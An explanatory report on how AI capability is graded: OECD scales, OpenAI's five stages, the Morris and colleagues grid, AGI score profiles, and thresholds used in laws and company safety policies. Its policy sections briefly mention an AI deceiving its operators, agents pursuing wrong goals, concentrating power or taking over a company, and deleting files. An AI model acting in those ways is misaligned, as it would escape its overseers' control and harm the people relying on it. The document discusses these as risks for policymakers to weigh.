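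The OECD's assessment of language models is most clearly out of date on problem solving. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several models now match or beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Level 3 covers problems like the word problems on human science and mathematics exams, and these models very likely reach it on that kind of work. The level also includes social and ethical reasoning, which these tests don't measure.

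In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart (Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to ‘increase efforts on developing personal AGI’* describes the announcement). This result does little to raise the model's level for problem solving, because the scale's levels depend mainly on how much of the problem a system must work out from an everyday situation, and Erdős had already stated his in precise mathematical terms. By the wording of the scale, disproving the conjecture is a level 2 task, like a textbook exercise.

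The OECD wrote that language models seemed unable to produce work that advances human thought, but the disproof does advance it. The typical language model's creativity rating of 2 is therefore out of date. The scale's overall rating of 3 may still be right, since it was based on AlphaZero.

Scientific research is one of the level 5 tasks on the knowledge scale, while systems at level 4 learn from their own experience and can help around the house. A model that makes a mathematical discovery can therefore do some level 5 work without having the abilities of level 4, although the experts had assumed that AI would acquire these abilities in order. Mathematical results are not evidence about the manipulation and robotics ratings, which may have remained more accurate.

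The age of the ratings matters because the OECD now uses the indicators to judge which jobs AI may affect. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026, compares AI's levels with those that each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for office and administrative workers. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, a one-level advance in AI's cognitive abilities would extend exposure to computing, finance and parts of management. If the ratings for these abilities are one level too low, the measure leaves out those jobs.

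Updating the ratings more often would help, but the descriptions also go out of date, because the upper levels list what AI lacked in 2024. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes grading tasks instead. Its 18 scales start at 0 and have no upper limit. Each has a written guide that a person or language model can use to grade how much of an ability a test question demands. A question that demands a lot of reasoning today will demand just as much in ten years, so new AI models don't make the guides obsolete, though judges still have to interpret them in the same way. The OECD's metacognition scale takes a similar approach, as its levels describe tasks.

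### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI shared a much shorter scale with employees at a company meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages, and PYMNTS gives more detail on two of them.

| Stage | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
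| 3 | Agents | Take actions for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

OpenAI told its employees that it was at stage 1 and close to stage 2, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* (2024). OpenAI has not published a procedure for deciding when a system has reached a stage, so outsiders can't check that placement. The reported definitions also don't include anything like the OECD's reliability condition.

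Apart from Reasoners, the stages describe kinds of work more than degrees of skill. An agent that spends days on a task and does it badly is still acting on a user's behalf. A system can also reach a later stage without passing through the earlier ones. The protein program AlphaFold arguably counts as an Innovator (stage 4) because it helps researchers develop drugs, but it can't hold a conversation, so it could also be judged to fit no stage.

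*Misnaming and other issues*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the upper stages don't describe human-level AI. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds in many general fields. No individual can do the work of a large organisation, so a system that could would be well beyond human level. The critique argues that even a Reasoner might qualify as superintelligent, because Bostrom also counts a mind that is just like a human one but faster. The objection is convincing for stage 5 if the organisation is large, but it is weaker for stage 2, since solving basic problems quickly falls far short of outperforming the best minds in many fields.

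Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, also points out that OpenAI never says which stage counts as AGI, the goal the scale was meant to track. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". An Agent is autonomous but may be worse than people at most jobs, and a system that can do the work of any organisation would surely qualify, so AGI presumably comes somewhere between stages 3 and 5.

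The question had commercial consequences because a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI's board declared that it had developed AGI. In mid-2025, Wired reported that tension over the definition of AGI had extended to an unreleased OpenAI research paper about the five levels, according to eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025).

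OpenAI's more recent announcements mention AGI but not the stages. After the unit distance result, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about AGI that speeds up research, helps companies and serves individuals. The first two aims resemble Innovators and Organizations, but Financial Express doesn't report that he claimed either stage. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026)). Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", but neither phrase corresponds to any of the five stages.

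## How performance levels differ from narrow and general intelligence

OpenAI's five stages combine kinds of work and degrees of skill in one scale. Morris and colleagues separate them in a grid, with six performance levels as rows and two columns, narrow and general. Narrow covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Each system belongs in a named cell, such as "Expert Narrow AI" or "Competent AGI".

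| Level | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes small jobs to people |
| 1, Emerging | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | Siri, and the best language models on some tasks | Empty |
| 3, Expert | Grammarly | Empty |
| 4, Exceptional | Deep Blue | Empty |
| 5, Superhuman | Stockfish | Empty (artificial superintelligence) |

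These placements date from September 2023. The 2025 revision did not change the chatbots' levels, so the general column describes models that are now three years old.

Stockfish is four levels above the ChatGPT of 2023 in performance, but it is classed as narrow and ChatGPT as general. Neither is ahead overall, because the grid has no rule for weighing performance against generality. One system is clearly ahead of another only if it is at least as high on both and higher on one. A Competent AGI would be clearly ahead of that ChatGPT and of Siri, but not of Stockfish.

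Morris and colleagues place the language models of 2023 in their grid twice. They rate the models as Competent narrow AI for short essays and simple coding, but as Emerging AGI overall, because the models were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depended on getting facts right. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes Morris and colleagues as rating current systems Competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level, which leaves out the overall rating.

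A system's performance and its generality can increase independently. By AI Impacts' dates, chess programs took 49 years to go from a beginner's rating to one above any person's. That spans nearly all the levels in the narrow column, but the programs still only played chess. A chatbot that writes passable letters in English, meanwhile, might learn to write equally passable ones in forty more languages. This would greatly widen its range without improving the quality of its letters.

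Performance and generality are partly dependent, however. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so a tester has to choose a level before measuring breadth. Suppose a chatbot takes 100 tests and reaches at least Emerging on 95 of them, at least Competent on 60 and at least Expert on 20. Its range is 95, 60 or 20 tasks, depending on the target level.

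Its overall grade depends on the word "most", since a Competent AGI has to be Competent on most cognitive tasks. The chatbot is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging AGI if it means nine in ten. Morris and colleagues don't set the share, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, because people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They write that a tester can rule out AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This test is much stricter, since a system that passed 95 of the 100 tasks could still fail it.

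The grid is most useful for sorting other people's definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGIs, and Morris and colleagues match their definition to Emerging AGI. They match OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work, to Exceptional AGI, three levels higher.

### Degrees of generality

Dividing AI into narrow and general puts AlphaGo, which plays only Go, in the same category as AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and propose five of them above a null value.

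| Degree | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
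| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

AlphaZero would be at G.2 on this scale. The scale also separates a self-driving car from a chess engine, unlike the grid from Morris and colleagues, who would count even a fully self-driving car as narrow.

But G.3 includes a wide range of systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give that generality rating to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it can use tools such as a web browser. They rate Claude higher on the other three properties they grade, which are autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

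The degrees also don't specify how well a system must do each task. G.3 is called "multiple task domain mastery", and it includes ChatGPT-3.5 because the chatbot can retrieve information, give advice and translate. But the model behind it ranked at the 3rd percentile of trainee plastic surgeons, which few people would call mastery. Under a stricter standard, ChatGPT-3.5 would drop a degree or more, so a degree of generality needs a performance level beside it, as the grid's columns do.

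Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, instead add a third column to the grid, "Broad", between the other two. It covers what they call specialized generalist intelligence, a system that beats 90% of skilled adults in at least one field and does nearly everything else at least as well as an unskilled person. One expert field is enough to reach the first stage. At the second stage, the system has mastered about 20% of everyday tasks and matches the median skilled adult across a broad range. At the third, it is an expert in about 90% of tasks, and the stage after that is Expert AGI.

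The 20% figure comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that a system with 20% of all skills could handle nearly 80% of typical situations. They don't test this assumption about everyday life and work.

Zhang and colleagues' "Broad" column also describes uneven ability rather than range, with systems weak in nearly every field and strong in a few. A system at the first stage already does enough to count as an Emerging AGI, which belongs in the general column, and is also expert in one field. Zhang and colleagues single out this pattern because they think developers will reach valuable uses sooner by making a general model excellent at something than by slowly improving it at everything. Doctors and programmers do seem to want high ability in particular fields, which a system's cell in the original grid doesn't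 show.

### Combining unequal grades

Suppose testers grade an invented system in five fields and find these percentiles of skilled adults.

| Field | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.9 | Exceptional |
| Programming | 95 | Expert |
| Translation | 92 | Expert |
| Planning | 60 | Competent |
| Remembering earlier work | 30 | Emerging |

The system is Emerging if graded by its weakest field, Competent by its mean of 75, Expert by its median of 92, and Exceptional by its strongest field. The rule in the grid can make it Expert, Competent or Emerging, depending on what "most" means, because it is at least Expert in three of the five fields, at least Competent in four, and at least Emerging in all five.

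The mean has another problem, because percentiles are not evenly spaced measures of skill. If skill follows a bell curve, the five results are 3.09, 1.64, 1.41, 0.25 and −0.52 standard deviations from the average. Their mean is 1.17, which corresponds to the 88th percentile, while the mean of the percentiles is the 75th. If the system improves at mathematics from beating 999 people in 1,000 to beating 9,999 in 10,000, the mean of the percentiles hardly changes, but the mean of the standard deviations rises to 1.30, or the 90th percentile. The system then becomes an Expert, even though it still can't remember last week.

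The way testers divide up the fields also matters. If they split memory into storing and retrieving, and the system is at the 30th percentile on both, the median of the six results falls from 92 to 76, and the system drops from Expert to Competent even though it hasn't changed.

The best rule depends on the work. The weakest field matters most when one job draws on all five fields and a failure in any of them spoils the result, as when an assistant running a long project forgets what it agreed to days earlier. The mean suits work that a manager can divide up, because gains in one part can make up for losses in another. The strongest field is enough for a mathematician who wants a single proof.

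### A total and its alternatives

*A Definition of AGI* grades a system by its mean score across ten domains. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scored 100 would be an AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
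| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall but did not improve in three domains. It was no better at storing new memories, so users had to provide background in every conversation. These scores are from October 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

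*A Definition of AGI* warns that the total score can mislead, since a system that scored 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. It recommends publishing the full profile of scores and concedes that other weightings would be reasonable. Three of the ten domains concern memory, for example, and counting them as one would change GPT-5's score to about 65%. Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because they require mastery of every domain, which many people with degrees don't have.

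Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the mean itself, because it lets a strength cancel out a weakness. He replaces it with a family of averages:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more, and at minus infinity only the weakest domain counts. Fourati applies the formula to the profiles from *A Definition of AGI*, using a version in which GPT-5 totals 58.

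| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure, the average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

The geometric mean of 16 depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one in a million. With a floor of 1%, the same profile gives about 39. His own measure averages over these values, so it is somewhat arbitrary for the same reason.

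Fourati also raises GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0% to 30% and leaves its other scores unchanged. The ordinary mean rises by 3 points, while by his formula the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. The larger increase reflects a real effect, since a system that has just gained a usable memory may well be useful for many new jobs. His other evidence is weaker. He compares GPT-5's 24 with its 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7 with its 6% on another hard test, and notes that the numbers are close. But a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities, and two near matches could easily be luck.

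Judging whether a system is AGI doesn't require a total score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, applies the same well-educated-adult standard and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 don't pass, because the definition requires parity across the full range of abilities and theirs are uneven. In effect this is the weakest-field rule, under which GPT-5 would have failed whether its total was 57 or 97.

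### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues don't give an overall score either. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. A system's capability profile is its percentile in each of the ten. So far the only profiles are of hypothetical systems. The researchers say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

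They still need a way to interpret a profile, and the patterns they pick out again depend on the weakest score. They expect a system below the median in even one faculty to struggle with some real work, and one above the median in all ten to do well in many settings. The invented system above would be in the first group if its five fields were faculties, however good it is at mathematics.

Being above the median in all ten faculties is much harder than being an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. But people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. An AI that met this standard would be more consistent than about 90% of the people in the sample, so describing it as merely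 matching the median is odd.

Burnell and colleagues and *A Definition of AGI* also disagree about whether tools should count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in search engine or database, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that better tools make a model more intelligent, just as a calculator would make a person more intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* treats such tools as workarounds that hide a weakness. A chatbot that looks up its old conversations in a database could therefore score well for memory under the first approach and badly under the second. The first approach is more useful to a buyer, while the second better predicts what happens when the workaround fails, for example on a task with weeks of accumulated detail.

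### Three tiers of evidence

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AGI has already arrived. They say general intelligence requires breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those domains). They don't think it requires perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or superintelligence, since no individual person has all of these.

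They judge a system's intelligence the way they think we judge other people's, by accumulating evidence, which they sort into three tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that leading language models meet the first two tiers, and that the third can't be necessary for intelligence because hardly any human meets it.

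In this approach, a system gets credit for what it can do, and a gap counts against it only if no intelligent person could have the same gap. Chen and colleagues use this argument to say that a system doesn't need a body. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted. The same argument could cover memory, since a person with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation. *A Definition of AGI* counts a lack of memory fully against a system because nearly every adult can remember things. The two sides could therefore agree on every score in GPT-5's profile and still disagree about whether an AGI has to match a typical person in each ability or only be as capable overall as somebody we would call intelligent.

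Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, rejects the comparison altogether. We infer intelligence in people from their behaviour because we don't fully understand how their minds produce it. He argues that language models are different because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and this known mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the mechanism can't explain.

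It's hard to see how any machine could pass this test, since everything an engineered system does is produced by its mechanism. Knowing what a system was trained for also does little to explain a particular ability. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but that doesn't tell us how anyone does long division. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four writers, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. In any case, Vannacci's objection concerns the word "intelligence" and doesn't affect a performance level, which depends only on results.

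### Jaggedness in 2026

Much stronger models are still jagged. In November 2026, six months after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%.

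The success rate varied far more with the kind of work than with its length.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and cover August to October. The other three rates are from a different breakdown, so the categories may overlap.

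None of these figures is a percentile, so they can't place the agents on the scale of Morris and colleagues. For that, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks to a sample of engineers, some of whom would also fail. The 46% average also depends on the mix of tasks, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring training at 79% and writing code for running models at 25%. If 40% of the tasks were monitoring, the average would be about 47%. If researchers then handed over more monitoring, so that it made up 60%, the average would rise to 57% even though the agents had not improved at either kind of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers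 delegate. A doubling in seven months is probably too large to be explained by those changes alone.

An uneven system can still be very valuable. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Some of the researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close checking. Both opinions can hold because a researcher can give an agent the jobs it does well and keep the others. When work can be divided this way, the mean, or even the strongest field, is a fairer summary than the weakest. If the company wanted agents to do the whole job without people, the 25% would matter much more.

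### Whether there is one quantity to grade

Psychologists have argued about whether intelligence is a single quantity since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a common factor, g, to explain it. The correlations are among the most dependable findings in psychology. According to Krakauer, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people across a set of tests. But Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the correlations would appear even without a single underlying ability if each test drew on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlapped.

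Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models. He collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 tests, and calculated how much of the variation a single number per model could capture. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and there are k tests, the share is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If four tests are unrelated (r = 0), a single number can capture only 25% of the variation in their results, the equivalent of one test. If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.9, it can capture 92.5%, and a model's result on one test closely predicts its results on the others.

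| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share captured by one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger, which helped with everything. In late 2024 they began training models to reason at length before answering, which helped more with mathematics and science than with recalling facts. If he is right, a single grade suited the chatbots of 2023 better than it suits later models.

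The evidence is thin, as Krakauer says. The last row has only four models. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, and when all the models score about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which lowers the correlations regardless of the models' abilities. The high correlations are weak evidence because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate across several years of releases, just as height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. A larger study that Krakauer cites, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They concluded that the tests measure achievement more than intelligence.

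Strong correlations are also compatible with jaggedness, because Krakauer compares models with each other, while a capability profile compares one model with people. If every new model were better than the last at both mathematics and memory, the two abilities would correlate perfectly, even if all the models were far above people at mathematics and far below them at memory.

Some researchers would stop ranking AI on a single scale. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a page from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises a *Science* article that proposes judging whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. Krakauer suggests speaking of the dimension of intelligence, so that humans, animals and machines can each be competent in different regions of the same space.

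Grading a task does not require a theory of intelligence or an answer to Spearman's question. FIDE rates chess players without taking a view on whether chess ability is part of something larger, and a driving examiner can pass a learner without measuring g. The five-field system above can likewise be graded for each role, and an employer can act on those grades. It is an Expert for a job that needs only mathematics and programming, since it reaches the 95th percentile or better in both, but it is Emerging for a job that also needs it to remember earlier work.

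Grading by performance level works for tasks that someone has tested. But people mean "general" intelligence to include work that nobody has thought to test, so it matters a great deal whether abilities go together. When one number captured 92% of the differences between models, a good result in mathematics was strong evidence that a model would also do better than its rivals at coding. Now that it captures 64%, the evidence is weaker, and an employer who needs a system that can plan has to test its planning.

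## What levels can and cannot tell policymakers

Officials who regulate, buy or plan for AI systems can use performance levels in several ways, but each depends on how carefully the levels were defined. The simplest use is as a shared vocabulary. Morris and colleagues think their second general level, Competent AGI, best matches most earlier definitions of AGI, including a proposal by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to test whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. OpenAI's definition is two levels higher. A minister who hears that AGI is three years away can ask which level the speaker means, because a system that matches the median skilled adult calls for different plans from one that outperforms 99% of skilled adults.

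A defined level also gives outsiders something to check, unlike a vague claim such as "GPT-4 is brilliant at law". OpenAI's claim about GPT-4's bar exam percentile named a test and implied a comparison group, so Martínez could identify that group and show that the figure was too high.

Levels also show change over time, as long as the thresholds stay fixed. On the Codeforces ladder, AlphaCode was a Pupil in 2022 and o3 was an International Grandmaster less than three years later. Someone who has never written a program can see from the titles how far apart the two systems are.

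Finally, a company or government can pick a level in advance and treat it as a warning. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was that capable, but it had a reason to act because it had written the threshold down beforehand.

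### Risk and autonomy

A performance level doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. The chess engine Stockfish has the highest grade a narrow system can get, but it is harmless. A much more obscure narrow system was more worrying. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported that they had taken a model that normally steered them away from toxic molecules and reversed it to seek them out. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The model couldn't hold a conversation or do arithmetic, so no measure of generality would have drawn attention to it.

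Zelikow and colleagues warn in their 2024 Hoover essay that developers may train narrow models for dangerous uses. They take no position on how soon AGI will arrive, and argue that governments need to be able to test for threats in any case. A rule that applies only to general systems would miss a narrow model built to generate molecules.

Making and using a poison takes many more steps than predicting one, however, and the researchers made none of theirs. A general system could help with more of those steps, such as finding suppliers or explaining why a reaction failed. Generality therefore matters to risk, and Morris and colleagues try to match their general levels to particular dangers. They expect Expert AGI to cause large-scale job losses, but also to reduce the harm that weaker systems do by carrying out tasks wrongly. They associate the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving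 its operators, with the two levels above that. They also point out that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter, since one that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous at a modest overall level.

Risk also depends on what people let a system do. Morris and colleagues grade this separately, with six autonomy levels.

| Autonomy level | Who does the work | Example | A risk it brings |
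|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | People do everything | Sketching with a pencil | None beyond the usual ones |
| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar | People lose skills |
| 2, Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | People trust it too much |
| 3, Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals | Training for chess with a chess program | People form attachments to it as if it were human |
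| 4, Expert | AI leads, and people guide it or do parts of the task | AI-led scientific discovery | Mass job losses |
| 5, Agent | AI acts on its own | An independent personal assistant | It pursues the wrong goals, or concentrates power |

"Expert" means different things on the two scales. On the performance scale it means beating 90% of skilled adults, and here it means taking the lead.

Better performance makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but people still decide which level to use. Morris and colleagues note that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, an examiner will want a learner to drive without help, and some people will drive for pleasure. The choice can greatly change the risk. Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to customers, which a clerk reads before sending, and then lets the same model move money between accounts. Its performance level hasn't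 changed, but its mistakes can now lose customers their savings instead of taking a clerk a minute to fix.

Morris and colleagues expected AI systems to reach high performance before they were given high autonomy. They thought Level 5 autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI, and listed personal assistants that act independently as not yet possible. But companies have already given weaker systems a lot of autonomy. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing research tasks without human help, though they failed at more than half of those that would take a person two to four hours. A weak system left alone is unlikely to succeed at a plot to take over a company, but it can still do harm by deleting files, which takes very little ability.

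### Cost, errors, copies and adoption

A grade doesn't show how much it cost to achieve. Sakana AI's agent spent about $1,300 on calls to other companies' models to win a four-hour programming contest, and Nvidia's system used up to 760 graphics processors to beat the best student at the informatics olympiad. An official who wants to use such a system for routine work needs to know its level on an ordinary budget, which may be one or two levels lower. The price matters much less to a security agency, because a hostile government can easily afford $1,300. Prices for a given ability also tend to fall, so an expensive result often shows what will soon be cheap.

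A percentile also does not measure how often a system is wrong. GPT-4 reached the 97th percentile of trainee plastic surgeons while getting 22% of the questions wrong. At that rate, a hospital that asked it 10,000 such questions a day would get 2,200 wrong answers daily. Nearly all the trainees got more questions wrong, so the hospital would still do better to ask GPT-4 than a trainee if its mistakes were no more serious than a trainee's and just as likely to be caught. A percentile does not show whether either condition holds, and because AI systems are jagged, their mistakes may come where a person would not think to look.

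A program's grade means something different for a country than a person's does, because the program can be copied. There were 1,889 chess Grandmasters in May 2026, and training another takes years. Stockfish, a chess program, is stronger than any of them, and anyone with a phone can run it for free. If a program became an expert at finding flaws in software, its owner could run as many copies as their computers allowed, and a government that counted it as one more expert would badly underestimate its effect.

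A thousand copies of an AI system aren't as good as a thousand experts when independent judgement matters. If three doctors are each wrong in about 20% of cases, independently of one another, their majority opinion will be wrong in about 10%. If three copies of a program with the same error rate all fail on the same cases, their majority opinion will still be wrong in about 20%. Copies let a system do more work, but they don't make it more reliable, and any fault appears in every copy at once.

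Levels do not predict how fast people will adopt a system. GPT-4's bar exam score in 2023 was high enough to pass, but American states license only people to practise law. A forecast of the number of lawyers based on the exam result alone would have ignored licensing rules, clients' preferences and who pays when the advice is wrong. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave adoption out because they grade potential. This choice is sensible for measuring ability and useful to governments, since a single vote can remove a legal barrier. But an employment ministry has to find adoption figures elsewhere.

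### What rules and contracts use as triggers

Laws and contracts need thresholds that trigger consequences. Lawmakers have mostly based these thresholds on things that are easier to count than performance levels, although levels seem like a natural choice.

| Trigger | Who has used it | Who judges whether a system has reached it | When they can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The European Union and California | The developer, from its own records | Before training starts |
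| Capability threshold | AI companies, in their safety frameworks | The company, sometimes with outside testers | After training |
| Arrival of AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft | At first OpenAI's board, and later a panel of experts as well | After the system exists |

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also add models below this threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

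A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, so a regulator can prepare before the system exists, whereas assigning a performance level requires a finished system to test. But compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more out of the same amount. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* adds that Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the rules for now, but it would have to keep falling as training methods improve.

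Companies' own frameworks use capability thresholds, which work like a descriptor scale. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level described dangerous abilities and the protections the company needed to have in place. Anthropic classified the chatbots of that time as level 2, and later applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

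These thresholds rightly don't refer to percentiles. A system at the 40th percentile of virologists wouldn't reach Competent on the scale of Morris and colleagues, but it would know far more virology than a novice. An official who waited for a system to reach Expert before worrying about weapons would probably be too late.

The weakness is that the company both writes the description and decides whether its product fits. "Companies should not grade their own homework", Zelikow and colleagues write, but they admit that government agencies may lack the skill to do all the testing. They propose that public AI safety institutes should at least be able to judge the quality of the companies' tests. They would leave elected governments, not the testers, to weigh the risks against the benefits.

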